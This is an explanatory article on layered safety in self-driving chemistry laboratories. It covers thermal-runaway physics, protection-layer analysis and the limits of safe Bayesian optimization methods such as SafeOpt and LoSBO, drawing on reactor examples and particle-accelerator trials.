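# Hardware interlocks and optimizer bounds as layers of safety in self-driving laboratories

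## How an automated reaction can run away, and what stands in the way

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm picks an experiment, automated equipment runs it, and the algorithm uses the result to choose the next one. Research groups use these laboratories to raise the yield of a reaction, tune a battery electrolyte or grow a better thin film, and some of the laboratories run overnight with nobody in the room. Several different kinds of safeguard keep them safe. An optimizer-level bound limits the conditions the algorithm may propose. Checking software can refuse a command before the equipment carries it out. An interlock is a device or circuit that blocks or stops an action when a set condition holds, whatever the controlling software commands. The standard example is a cutoff that disconnects an overheating heater.

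*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a bad command to a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce material or create a hazard. Older laboratory automation had enclosures and interlocks, but according to *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) it still depended on people to set it up, supervise it and step in. Those people were a safeguard, because they could smell solvent or see a flask start to boil. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) urged the field to build replacements for this safeguard before it moves on to a wider range of chemistry.

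The most important hazard here is a runaway reaction, which produces heat faster than the equipment removes it and so speeds itself up.

### From the proposal to the vessel

The optimizer is the algorithm that chooses each experiment, usually by Bayesian optimization. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) describes how this works. The optimizer fits a statistical model, called the surrogate, to the results so far. For any untried set of conditions $x$, the surrogate gives a predicted result and an uncertainty, which is small near tested conditions and large far from them. An acquisition function combines the prediction and uncertainty into a score. A common choice is expected improvement, the average of $\max\{0, f(x) - y_{\text{best}}\}$ over the surrogate's probability distribution for $f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the result at $x$ and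 $y_{\text{best}}$ is the best result to date. A condition can therefore score well because its predicted result is high or because the uncertainty is large enough that the result could be much better than predicted. The laboratory runs the top-scoring condition, adds the result to the data and repeats. By design, this method tests conditions where data are sparse, and it accounts for heat in the vessel only if someone has included heat in the objective or the constraints.

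*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system in which experiments proposed by software reach the pumps. Óptima is a language-model agent that sets up and supervises Bayesian optimization campaigns. In one five-day campaign, it ran 23 valid experiments on a light-driven reaction using RoboChem-Flex, a modular flow-chemistry platform, and raised the best yield from 30% to 59%. Measurements arrived roughly once an hour, and the platform ran unattended overnight.

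Each proposal starts in an optimizer service as seven values: the photocatalyst, the oxidant, the amount of each, the amount of trifluoroacetic anhydride (the reagent that supplies the fluorine), the time in the reactor, and the light intensity. The operator's files set the search space, which is where an optimizer-level bound acts. A Python program that the agent wrote beforehand turns the values into a request the platform can execute, replacing reagent names with the platform's identifiers and converting units. The request then goes to RoBridge, a service on the robot's computer that runs the software checks. RoBridge admits one campaign at a time, rejects requests that conflict with the robot's recorded state, and compares the conditions with the hardware's limits. It also blocks all chemistry until a technician has certified the physical layout of the vials. The device-control software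 moves the sampler and syringe pumps only after these steps.

When a reaction needs heat, the device driver (the program that communicates with a particular instrument) sends a set point, such as 60 °C, to a temperature controller. The controller compares the set point with a thermometer reading and adjusts the heater or the coolant. Such controllers and the software that commands them make up the basic control system. An interlock that cuts the power can be installed between the controller and the heater or pump. The vessel itself may have a relief device, a valve or bursting disc that opens at a set pressure without any command.

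The software that runs an automated reaction relies on numbers that describe the equipment, and some of those numbers are wrong. In the RoboChem-Flex campaign, the operator's table and the platform's general description both gave the light intensity as 0 to 100%, but the mounted lamp array had only five settings. The agent found the discrepancy and used the five settings. In a second campaign that Möller and colleagues report, on a platform that mixes liquids and measures the angle at which a droplet meets a surface, the search space allowed 60% ethanol, although the equipment could reach only about 50%. The optimizer proposed 60%, the campaign program recorded the failure as an angle of 180°, and the next eight proposals all stayed below 20% ethanol, well away from the better results. Nobody was in danger, but a mistyped temperature limit would enter a campaign in the same way.

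Set points have a similar weakness. Wakabayashi and Otsuka note that the temperature at a sample can differ substantially from the heater's set point or the thermocouple reading, and that the difference can change as calibration drifts. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes a safety framework for these laboratories, uses the term "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" for the wider problem that a well-formed command can still be dangerous to execute.

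### Why the heat gets away

For a stirred vessel of volume $V$, the heat balance is

$$\rho c_p V \frac{dT}{dt} = (-\Delta H_r)\, r(T)\, V \;-\; UA\,(T - T_c).$$

The left side is the heat that goes into warming the contents, where $\rho c_p$ is the heat capacity per litre. The first term on the right is heat production, the heat released per mole times the reaction rate $r$ times the volume. The last term is heat removal through a wall of area $A$ to a coolant at temperature $T_c$, where $U$ measures how easily heat crosses the wall. Removal rises linearly with temperature, but production rises exponentially because the reaction rate does. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the rule of thumb that the rate doubles with every 10 °C rise.

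For a fixed composition, heat production plotted against temperature is a curve and heat removal is a straight line. In a reactor with adequate cooling, the two cross twice. The reactor is stable at the lower crossing, because a slight warming raises removal more than production and the temperature falls back. At the upper crossing, production rises faster than removal, so after a slight warming the temperature keeps climbing. Warmer coolant shifts the line to the right, and slower stirring flattens it. If either change is large enough, the crossings meet and disappear. The reactor then has no steady temperature, and it heats up until the reagents run out or something breaks.

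When a reaction runs away, pressure is usually what makes the equipment fail. HSE notes in its guidance on reaction hazards that the temperature itself may not be the major danger, but the pressure it produces can burst the equipment. The pressure comes from violent boiling or from gas, and the heat may also set off a decomposition that releases more heat and gas.

Size works in the laboratory's favour. Production grows with volume and removal with surface, so a vessel twice as large in every dimension makes eight times the heat and has four times the wall. A recipe can behave impeccably in a 5 mL vial and run away in a production reactor. (It follows that a clean record in the vial is weak evidence about anything larger.)

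Whether an optimizer steers toward the dangerous region depends on its objective, and common objectives favor that direction. *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* (2026) deals with reactors in which one reagent flows gradually into another. A faster feed shortens the batch, but the cooling system must remove the resulting heat. If the objective is output per hour, the best-scoring conditions may well lie close to the cooling limit. *Safe(r) self-driving labs*, a forum post by a writer with wet-lab experience, raises the same concern about yield and speed targets in general, and gives the example of a protocol that runs a chromatography instrument above its rated pressure.

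An optimizer also varies some of the conditions that can cause accidents. The European Commission (2016), in a bulletin that draws on 90 runaway accidents, identifies failed cooling as the most frequent cause. It also reprints a standard list of events that can start a runaway, including high reactant concentration, high or low catalyst concentration, a change of catalyst type and a change in residence time. Most of the seven variables in the RoboChem-Flex campaign are on the list. This does not make that campaign hazardous, because the list covers departures from the recipe in industrial plants, but an optimization campaign makes such departures on purpose, many times a week. A wrong proportion was enough to start one accident in the bulletin. An operator charged a resin reactor with 30 tonnes of one ingredient instead of the 20 in the recipe, and the explosion killed three people.

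### How hot it can get

The damage a runaway can do depends on how much chemical energy remains in the vessel when cooling stops. The usual estimate assumes that no heat escapes (adiabatic conditions). This is close to true for a large reactor; Industria Química compares one that has lost its cooling to a perfectly insulated flask. A small vessel loses some heat through its walls, so the estimate overstates the danger.

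The adiabatic temperature rise is the energy per litre divided by the heat capacity per litre. Take a reaction that releases 150 kJ per mole, a reagent at 2 mol/L, and a heat capacity of 2 kJ per litre per kelvin, a reasonable figure for an organic solvent:

$$\Delta T_{ad} = \frac{150 \times 2}{2} = 150\ \text{K}.$$

The full 150 K appears only if none of the reagent has reacted yet. Safety engineers therefore scale it by the unreacted fraction $X_{ac}$ to get the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction (MTSR), the highest temperature the intended reaction can reach after a cooling failure. Lecture notes from Masaryk University (2020) give the formula, with $T_p$ the process temperature. At 60 °C with 40% of the reagent unreacted,

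$$\text{MTSR} = T_p + X_{ac}\,\Delta T_{ad} = 60 + 0.4 \times 150 = 120\ ^\circ\text{C}.$$

By the rule of thumb, a mixture of the same composition reacts about 64 times as fast at 120 °C as at 60 °C. The formula holds only if the feed stops as soon as the cooling fails, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary*. A pump that keeps running after that adds more energy, and the maximum temperature is then higher than the formula predicts.

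A limit on temperature alone achieves little. If the concentration is raised to 3 mol/L and the set point stays at 60 °C, the adiabatic rise becomes 225 K, and the same 40% of unreacted reagent now takes the vessel to 150 °C. A bound that caps the set point at 60 °C would allow that recipe. A lower set point can be even worse. If the reaction at 40 °C and the original concentration is so slow that 80% of the reagent remains when the cooling fails, the vessel reaches 40 + 0.8 × 150 = 160 °C, hotter than in the original case. The European Commission's list of initiating events also includes low operating temperature, presumably for this reason.

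How dangerous 120 °C is depends on the rest of the chemistry. *Review on hazard classification methodology*, a student report by Prach and Zhao at Purdue University, summarizes the Stoessel scheme, which the pharmaceutical industry commonly uses. The scheme compares the MTSR with two other temperatures. The first is the technical limit of the equipment, which is the boiling point in an open vessel or the temperature at the highest permissible pressure in a closed one. The second is the temperature at which a decomposition, with no heat loss, would take 24 hours to reach its maximum rate. In class 1, the mildest, a runaway stops short of both. In class 5, the runaway triggers the decomposition before the mixture reaches the technical limit, and the heat may be too much for boiling or a relief valve to handle. The only safety measures left are to dump the contents or to quench the reaction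 with a cold diluent or an inhibitor.

Which hardware would protect the vessel depends on the recipe, and the optimizer changes the recipe. A new solvent has a different boiling point, and a higher concentration raises the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction (MTSR), so two consecutive experiments on the same equipment could fall in different criticality classes.

### The layers in order

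HSE advises firms first to remove or reduce the hazard, then to control the process so that a runaway does not start, and finally to add protection that limits the harm if one does. The table applies this advice to the example reactor. The trigger temperatures are only illustrative.

| Layer | What it does | In the 60 °C example |
|---|---|---|
| Safer chemistry, smaller quantities | Cuts the energy available | Slow feed keeps the unreacted share low |
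| Basic control system | Holds the set point | Controller increases cooling at 61 °C |
| Alarm | Calls a person | Message goes out at 70 °C |
| Trip | Moves the equipment to a safe state automatically | Separate circuit cuts heater and feed pump at 80 °C |
| Relief | Vents the vessel before it ruptures | Bursting disc opens into a catch tank |
| Containment | Holds the pressure or whatever escapes | Strong vessel, closed and ventilated enclosure |

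Emergency quench belongs near the bottom of the table, beside relief, because it too acts after a runaway has started. HSE notes that firms rarely rely on such protective measures alone, and that specifying them takes detailed knowledge of how the reaction behaves during a runaway. A firm can get that knowledge for a production recipe from calorimetry, which measures the heat a reaction gives off, but nobody has it for a recipe that an optimizer has just generated. The designer therefore has to size the equipment for the worst recipe the search space permits.

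HSE's order does not include limits inside an optimizer, but such a limit can have the same effect as the measures in the top row. If it keeps the concentration below 0.5 mol/L, the adiabatic rise in the example stays under 37.5 K and the reaction can do little harm. However, this protection lasts only as long as the software is correct. A dilute stock solution imposes the same limit without software.

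Alarms are the safety layer that suffers most when people leave the building. The A-Lab in Berkeley makes and tests new inorganic materials around the clock, and a jammed rack or a spilled sample halts its robots. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes how a sleeping graduate student then gets an e-mail and a Slack alert, and can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try a fix. This seems adequate for a jammed rack, but it is probably too slow for a reaction whose rate doubles with every 10 °C rise, unless the student wakes easily and the reaction develops slowly.

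Halting the system can also be dangerous, because the contents of a flask keep reacting after the robots have safely stopped. If the halt stops the stirrer or the coolant pump, the reaction loses the cooling that kept it at the lower crossing. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which state is safe for each piece of equipment.

### What a layer must prove

A long list of safeguards can seem to offer more protection than it does, and the chemical industry has rules about which safeguards count. These rules are part of layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probabilities of the layers behind it. This calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently, which is why they are called independent protection layers. The glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers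 (AIChE), defines one as any device, system or action that can stop a scenario before its bad outcome, provided that neither the initiating event nor another layer impairs it. LOPA took its standard form in a 2001 book, which AIChE traces to a 1997 conference on process safety.

Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note from a process-safety consultancy, explains the tests a safeguard must pass to count as an independent protection layer. The safeguard must be effective, meaning that it prevents the consequence in time when it works as designed. It must be independent of the initiating event and of every other layer counted. It must be dependable, with a known probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. It must also be auditable, so that people can periodically test that it still works. The industry's fuller list adds protection against unauthorized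 changes and a formal procedure for authorized ones.

These tests apply to one scenario at a time, and Primatech stresses that a safeguard may pass in one and fail in another. For example, an optimizer-level bound that caps the set point at 60 °C is effective if the surrogate favours 120 °C. It is ineffective if the coolant pump fails during a permitted 60 °C experiment, because the proposed temperature was within the limit. The bound is not independent if it runs in the same program as the optimizer, because one software fault can produce the bad proposal and disable the limit. It is more likely to be independent on a separate computer, unless both machines read their limits from the same incorrect file.

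That last case is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or mistaken belief disables several safeguards together. Primatech's rule is to credit only one of the affected safeguards. The classic example is loss of a utility. If the coolant circulator and the control computer in a laboratory share an electrical circuit, a single blown fuse starts the runaway and switches off the software that was supposed to respond, but does not affect a bursting disc on the same vessel.

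*Safe-SDL* describes the levels of its architecture, from planning software down to controllers next to the equipment, as "multiple independent protection layers". The layers may be independent, but a diagram cannot establish that. For example, two checks that run on different computers can fail together if both rely on the same thermometer.

An optimizer bound is easier to change than a bursting disc, which someone has to replace with a spanner. After the failed 60% ethanol proposal, Óptima sensibly cut the upper bound to 50% and started a new campaign, with the operator's approval. But it could have raised the bound just as easily, and safety would then have depended on how carefully the operator read the request.

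Any such arrangement has a last layer, and if that layer fails, only luck can prevent an accident. The question is whether a limit inside the optimizer can ever pass these tests for a scenario that could hurt someone, or whether the last layer has to be a device that still works when the software is wrong, frozen or switched off.

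## SafeOpt and the limits of a bound inside the optimizer

A limit inside an optimizer can take three forms. A fixed range confines a single variable, for example keeping the temperature between 10 and 100 °C. A known constraint is a formula relating several variables, which the chemist writes before the campaign starts. When nobody can write the formula, the optimizer can use a learned constraint, which it estimates from measurements during the campaign. SafeOpt, a popular algorithm for learned constraints, has a mathematical guarantee of safety, so it is the most plausible candidate for a bound that people could rely on when other safeguards fail.

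### Ranges, formulas and learned limits

Fixed ranges are easy to set, but they don't account for how variables interact. *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* (Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a campaign that compares solvents. Water boils at 100 °C and tetrahydrofuran at 66 °C, yet an optimizer with one temperature range of 10 to 100 °C can propose tetrahydrofuran at 95 °C. Most optimization software of the time treated every combination of permitted values as available. Hickman and colleagues extended their optimizer, Gryffin, so that a chemist can define the feasible combinations in a constraint function of a few lines of code.

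One of their tests simulated the flow synthesis of modified buckminsterfullerene, a carbon-cage molecule for organic solar cells. Two pumps could each deliver up to 200 µL per minute, but the total flow had to stay between 10 and 310 µL per minute, and neither flow could be more than twice the other. To find its next proposal, Gryffin draws random conditions, discards those that violate the constraints and improves the rest in small steps, stopping when a step would violate one. It obeyed the constraints throughout, as expected, because checking a formula requires no experiment and involves no uncertainty.

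A formula can also express a thermal limit. In the example reactor of the previous section, each mole per litre of reagent can heat the contents by 75 K. Suppose the vessel must never exceed 120 °C, and assume pessimistically that none of the reagent has reacted when the cooling fails. The constraint is then

$$T + 75\,c \le 120,$$

with $T$ in °C and the concentration $c$ in mol/L. At 60 °C it caps the concentration at 0.8 mol/L. It rejects the 3 mol/L recipe that a simple 60 °C cap would allow, and also the slow 40 °C recipe that left most of its reagent unreacted. But it rejects the original 2 mol/L recipe too, which stayed within 120 °C only because 60% of the reagent had already reacted. A less wasteful formula would need the unreacted fraction, and nobody knows that for a recipe that has never run. (The 75 K is also a property of one particular reaction, so a new reagent needs a new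 number.)

Learned constraints are meant to fill this gap. Constrained Bayesian optimization, the older approach, aims only for a final answer that respects the limit, and it may break the limit on the way there. Safe Bayesian optimization tries to keep every experiment within the limit. Wakabayashi and Otsuka list unsafe operation beside peeling films and short-circuited devices as failures that call for a failure-aware or constrained optimizer. A lab can tolerate a peeled film while the optimizer learns, but it cannot risk a burst vessel, so the difference between the two approaches matters a great deal for hazardous work.

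There is a good case for having bounds of all three kinds. They use few resources, and they act before anything is mixed, when the worst outcome is a skipped experiment. They also reduce equipment trips. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* that restarting an accelerator takes time after its protection system has stopped the beam. A trip can also lose information. In their experiments, the protection system acted before the instruments had registered the offending reading, so the optimizer never received the size of the violation. With 224 learned constraints, the safe algorithms needed about 1.5 seconds per step, compared with 0.01 seconds for the version without constraints. The extra time is negligible for a laboratory that runs one experiment an hour.

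### How SafeOpt enlarges a safe region

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015. It searches for the highest value of an unknown function $f(x)$ while trying only conditions where $f(x)$ is at least some threshold $h$. In the original version, $f(x)$ is both the quantity to maximize and the measure of safety, while later versions use separate functions for the safety limits.

For a concrete case, let $x$ be the temperature of a reactor whose jacket can remove 100 W, and let $f(x)$ be the cooling left to spare. The operator wants at least 20 W in reserve, so $h = 20$. Two runs have already taken place. The reaction produced 20 W at 30 °C and 40 W at 40 °C, which left reserves of 80 W and 60 W. SafeOpt then works as follows:

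1. It begins with a safe starting set, $S_0$, of conditions that someone already knows to be safe. Here these are 30 °C and 40 °C.
2. It fits a Gaussian process, the most common kind of surrogate, with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ at each condition.
3. It computes a pessimistic limit $\ell(x) = \mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x)$ and an optimistic limit $u(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x)$, and keeps the tightest limits found so far.
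4. It adds a new condition $x'$ to the safe set if some condition $x$ already in the set satisfies
$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x, x') \ge h,$$
where $d$ is the distance between the two and $L$, the Lipschitz constant, is the steepest rate at which $f$ can change.
5. Within the safe set, it picks out the conditions that could still be the best and those that could help to enlarge the set. It runs whichever of these has the widest gap between its two limits.

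Suppose the model estimates a reserve of 60 W at 40 °C, with a standard deviation of 3 W, and $\beta$ is 2. The pessimistic limit is then 54 W. The two runs suggest that the reserve falls by 2 W per degree, so the operator sets $L = 2$. The algorithm can then add every temperature up to $(54 - 20)/2 = 17$ degrees higher, or 57 °C, to the safe set.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions: the starting set is safe, $L$ is an upper bound on the slope, and, with probability $1 - \delta$, the true function lies between the two limits at every condition and every step of the campaign. If these hold, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the algorithm runs no unsafe experiment in the entire campaign. But if $\beta$ is too small, the limits are too narrow, and the algorithm can label dangerous conditions as safe. Some popular variants drop $L$ altogether and rely on $\beta$ for the guarantee.

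### The number that the guarantee needs

The mathematics does provide a value for $\beta$. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the form that most analyses of SafeOpt use:

$$\beta_t = \|f\|_k + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}.$$

Here $R$ describes the size of the measurement noise, and $\delta$ is the failure probability the user accepts. The term $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most that $t-1$ measurements could reveal about the function, so it grows during the campaign. A user can estimate or compute each of these, but $\|f\|_k$, the norm of the unknown function in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), is hard to estimate.

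The name is forbidding, but the idea is fairly simple. A Gaussian process relies on a kernel, $k(x, x')$, a formula for how strongly the results at two conditions should resemble each other. A typical kernel looks like a smooth bump, high when the two conditions are close and near zero when they are far apart. Adding up many such bumps, some upward and some downward, with different heights $\alpha_i$ and centres $x_i$, produces a great variety of curves. The RKHS is the family of curves that a given kernel can build in this way, and the norm of a curve is

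$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(x_i, x_j)}.$$

If the kernel's peak has height 1, a single bump of height 3 has norm 3. A curve that drops sharply over a short distance has a large norm because it needs tall bumps of opposite sign side by side. The norm therefore measures how large and how abrupt the function is, relative to the chosen kernel.

An engineer has no obvious way to find this number for a reactor. It is not a physical quantity that a calorimeter could measure, and it changes with the choice of kernel. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found that, except in trivial cases, none turns realistic prior knowledge into an upper bound. Safety requires an upper bound, but the standard calculations from a finite set of data points give lower bounds.

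Programmers have dealt with this by choosing $\beta$ themselves. Published implementations set it to a constant 2, 3 or 4, and Fiedler and colleagues knew of none that used the theoretical value. Using a constant voids the guarantee, though it may work well in practice. If the norm of the function is 10, the formula gives a $\beta$ of more than 10 even before the noise term, at least five times the usual 2.

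### How often the shortcut fails

Fiedler and colleagues then used simulations to measure how often this shortcut fails. They generated 100 random one-dimensional functions, each with a norm of 10. For every function they created 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 points each, fitted a Gaussian process to each data set and checked whether limits with $\beta = 2$ contained the whole function. On average, the limits failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, larger than the average. The shortcut must therefore have worked almost perfectly for many functions and very badly for others, and a user with one real reactor has no way of knowing which kind of function describes it.

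A limit that fails somewhere does not necessarily lead to an unsafe experiment, since the algorithm may never go there. So they also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times per function, with different values for $\beta$ or for the norm $B$ in its formula. The results, including those for LoSBO, a replacement that they propose, were as follows:

| Algorithm | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, all functions | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
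|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta = 2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm set too low ($B = 2.5$) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm ($B = 10$) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm set too high ($B = 20$) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

Performance here is the share of the distance from the safety threshold to the true maximum that the algorithm covered. The figure of 2,862 unsafe runs in 10,000 is for the worst of the 100 functions, and the average was about 4%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, and with $\delta = 0.01$ it allows at most 100 unsafe runs in 10,000. When the norm was too low, the worst function had 1,338 unsafe runs.

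In the row for the correct norm, SafeOpt was perfectly safe, but almost a third of the runs made no progress because the pessimistic limits were so wide that no new condition qualified. Doubling the norm for extra caution stopped two runs in three. Users will tend to lower $\beta$ too far, because they notice immediately when a campaign fails to start, while a $\beta$ that is slightly too small goes unnoticed until it leads to an unsafe experiment.

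The test conditions also favored the algorithm. In the main comparison, the functions had a single variable, and the Gaussian process used the same kernel that had generated them. When the researchers instead configured SafeOpt for a function four times as smooth as the real one, violations occurred even with the correct norm.

### Repairs, and what each one assumes

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. The statistical model still chooses which experiment looks most useful, but the safe set depends only on measurements, a limit $E$ on the measurement error and the Lipschitz constant $L$. After a measurement $y$ at condition $x$, a new condition $x'$ joins the safe set if

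$$y - E - L\,d(x, x') \ge h.$$

The proof is that the true value at $x$ is at least $y - E$ and can fall by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. If $E$ and $L$ are correct, every experiment is certain to be safe, whatever the Gaussian process predicts. The user can then tune $\beta$ freely, because a poor value only slows the search.

A maximum slope is easier for an engineer to reason about than an RKHS norm. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. It is still easy to get wrong. In the example reactor, the operator took $L = 2$ W per degree from runs at 30 and 40 °C. Under the rule of thumb that reaction rates double every 10 °C, the heat output at 57 °C is about 130 W, rather than the 74 W implied by that slope, and the jacket can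 remove only 100 W. With an error limit of 6 W, LoSBO would have admitted 57 °C just as SafeOpt did.

A slope limit that holds up to 60 °C would have to be about 11 W per degree, which shrinks the permitted step from 17 degrees to 3. Measuring the slope where it is steepest would mean running the experiments that the bound is meant to prevent, and Fiedler and colleagues reject estimates of $L$ from trial queries for this reason. In their tests they computed $L$ from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%, so the zeros in LoSBO's row show that the method works when it is given a correct $L$.

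*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm during the campaign. The method generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and sets the bound near the largest of their norms. As measurements accumulate, the random functions resemble the real one more closely and the bound tightens. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate fell below the true norm only twice. The algorithm then tuned two settings of a real balancing pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment.

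This approach requires a new assumption, that the norm of the real function and the norms of the random ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution that real functions come from, so the random functions amount to a prior belief about the reactor. With their settings, the guarantee is also weaker than the word "safe" might suggest. They allow a 10% chance that the norm estimate is too low and a 1% chance that the limits fail for other reasons, which gives a safety probability of $0.9 \times 0.99$, or about 89%, for a whole campaign, and the theorem gives even that figure with only 99% confidence. The observed record was better, but a safety case would have to cite the guarantee.

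A different approach requires the user to accept a violation rate above zero, but its guarantee doesn't depend on knowing how smooth the constraint is. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, widen or narrow the safe set according to how often recent experiments broke the limit. At a 5% violation rate, a campaign of 200 experiments may break the limit ten times. The method is therefore reasonable when a violation ruins a sample, but not when it ruptures a vessel.

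Runaway reactions are a particular problem for all methods that rely on smoothness. Tokmak and colleagues note that abrupt behaviour is most likely in the unsafe region. Their example is a system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by a factor $a$ at each step. It settles at $a = 0.9999$ but moves away without limit at $a = 1.0001$. A cooled reactor behaves similarly near the point where it can no longer hold a steady temperature, and a one-degree change in a set point there can turn an uneventful run into a runaway. Such a reactor would look smooth in measurements taken well inside the safe region.

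### The Williams-Otto reactor

The Williams-Otto reactor is a standard test problem in chemical engineering, a simulated vessel in which raw materials A and B turn into useful products P and E and an unwanted by-product G. Lee and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering*, compared SafeOpt on it with three relatives: GoOSE, which explores only where this helps the search, a trust-region method, which limits each move to the neighbourhood of the last, and StableOpt, which looks for conditions that stay good under disturbance. They report that SafeOpt and GoOSE have trouble with continuous variables because both need a grid of candidate conditions, and that neither of them, nor StableOpt, can manage several safety constraints at once. (Other groups have since 2016 published SafeOpt variants with multiple constraints, so this applies to the basic version.)

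The grid is a serious practical obstacle. The RoboChem-Flex campaign described earlier had seven variables. With ten levels each, they give ten million combinations, which SafeOpt would have to reassess after every experiment. A coarser grid saves computing time, but neighbouring points may be so far apart that the pessimistic limit can never show the next one to be safe. Some variables hardly fit the scheme, because SafeOpt relies on the distance between two conditions and it is not obvious what the distance between two photocatalysts should be.

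In *ECCBO*, Krishnamoorthy (2024) uses the same simulated reactor for a design without learned constraints. The optimizer chooses set points for the two quantities that have limits, the fraction of G (at most 0.08) and the fraction of unreacted A (at most 0.12). Ordinary feedback controllers, rather than the optimizer, then adjust the temperature and the feed of B until the measured fractions match the set points. The optimizer can only pick set points within the limits, so a fixed range replaces the learned constraints. Krishnamoorthy proves that the reactor never violates a limit at steady state, without assuming anything about the Gaussian process.

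This arrangement is elegant and probably the most practical of those discussed here, because it uses equipment that process engineers already know how to tune. But the proof assumes perfect control, meaning that the controllers always bring the reactor to its set point eventually, and the reactor can exceed a limit before it gets there. In the simulation, when the feed of A jumped from 1 to 1.9 kg/s, the fraction of unreacted A temporarily rose above its limit of 0.12, although the optimizer's set point stayed within the limit throughout. A brief excursion does little harm here because the limits concern the composition of the product. If the limit were the temperature at which the reactor's contents decompose, a brief excursion could cause an accident.

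The design also shifts responsibility for safety from the optimizer to the basic control system. Accidents commonly begin with a controller that has a faulty sensor or a stuck valve, and when that happens, the optimizer's bound fails too. Under layer-of-protection analysis, the bound would therefore not count as independent of the initiating event.

### Trials on two particle accelerators

The best evidence from real hardware comes from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. Its SwissFEL machine accelerates electrons to produce very short X-ray pulses, and operators spend a lot of time adjusting magnets and other settings to make the pulses brighter. Bad settings let electrons stray from the beam, and over time these electrons damage the permanent magnets around it. Each measurement takes less than a second, so an optimizer can take hundreds of steps in one session.

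SafeOpt's grid search was impractical with dozens of settings. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by searching along one line at a time. The algorithm runs SafeOpt on a line through the best settings so far, moves to the best safe point it finds there, and chooses a new line. In one run at SwissFEL, 600 steps over about 15 minutes produced brighter pulses than the experts' previous settings. The safe version stayed within its limit, which also seemed to speed up the search by ruling out poor regions.

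However, the limit in that test was mainly a minimum pulse energy, meant to keep the beam useful for other researchers during tuning rather than to prevent damage. The monitors that detect stray electrons were unavailable for technical reasons. The result shows that the algorithm can stay within a learned limit on a real machine with noisy measurements, but it is little evidence that the algorithm can protect equipment.

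The 2022 trials came much closer to that. At SwissFEL, Kirschner and colleagues combined 16 loss monitors into one constraint and observed no losses. At the institute's High-Intensity Proton Accelerator, whose beam carries 1.3 megawatts, they constrained 224 signals, each of which can make the machine's interlock stop the beam. Most were currents and temperatures in the collimators (blocks that trim the beam) or readings from beam-loss monitors. Where a signal had a warning level below its trip level, the optimizer used the warning level, which left a margin for mistakes.

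At low beam current, two methods without safety constraints tripped the interlock, one at step 12 and the other at step 19. The safe methods did not trip it. At full production current, with 16 magnets to adjust, an evolutionary algorithm without constraints tripped the interlock after 50 steps. One of the safe variants tripped it after 110 steps, and another completed the task twice without a trip.

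Kirschner and colleagues could offer only likely explanations for the failure. That experiment used an earlier configuration, which merged all 224 signals into one by taking whichever was closest to its limit. The merged signal may have changed too abruptly for the model. The configuration also had no safety margin, so noise in a signal near its limit could have been enough to cause the failure. If such a failure occurs, they recommend more conservative settings, including a margin like the one they used at low current, 10% below the critical value.

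This is good advice, but the team learned it only after the trip. They could learn this way safely because a system separate from the optimizer shut off the beam when the limit failed. They acknowledge that the guarantee of any safe optimization method can fail if the machine does something the algorithm's model did not allow for. Experts at the accelerator also chose the allowed ranges and inspected plots of the predicted safe region during the search, a form of supervision that an overnight campaign lacks.

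The arrangement at the proton accelerator, with a learned bound at the warning level and an interlock at the trip level, is close to what chemical laboratories should use. But like many laboratory designs, it relies on the same signals for both layers. The optimizer learned its limits from the signals that drive the interlock, so a monitor stuck at a low reading would make both protections fail.

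### What lies outside the mathematics

Even if a laboratory knows the correct norm or slope, its noise is within bounds, and the guarantee holds exactly, accidents can still happen in several ways.

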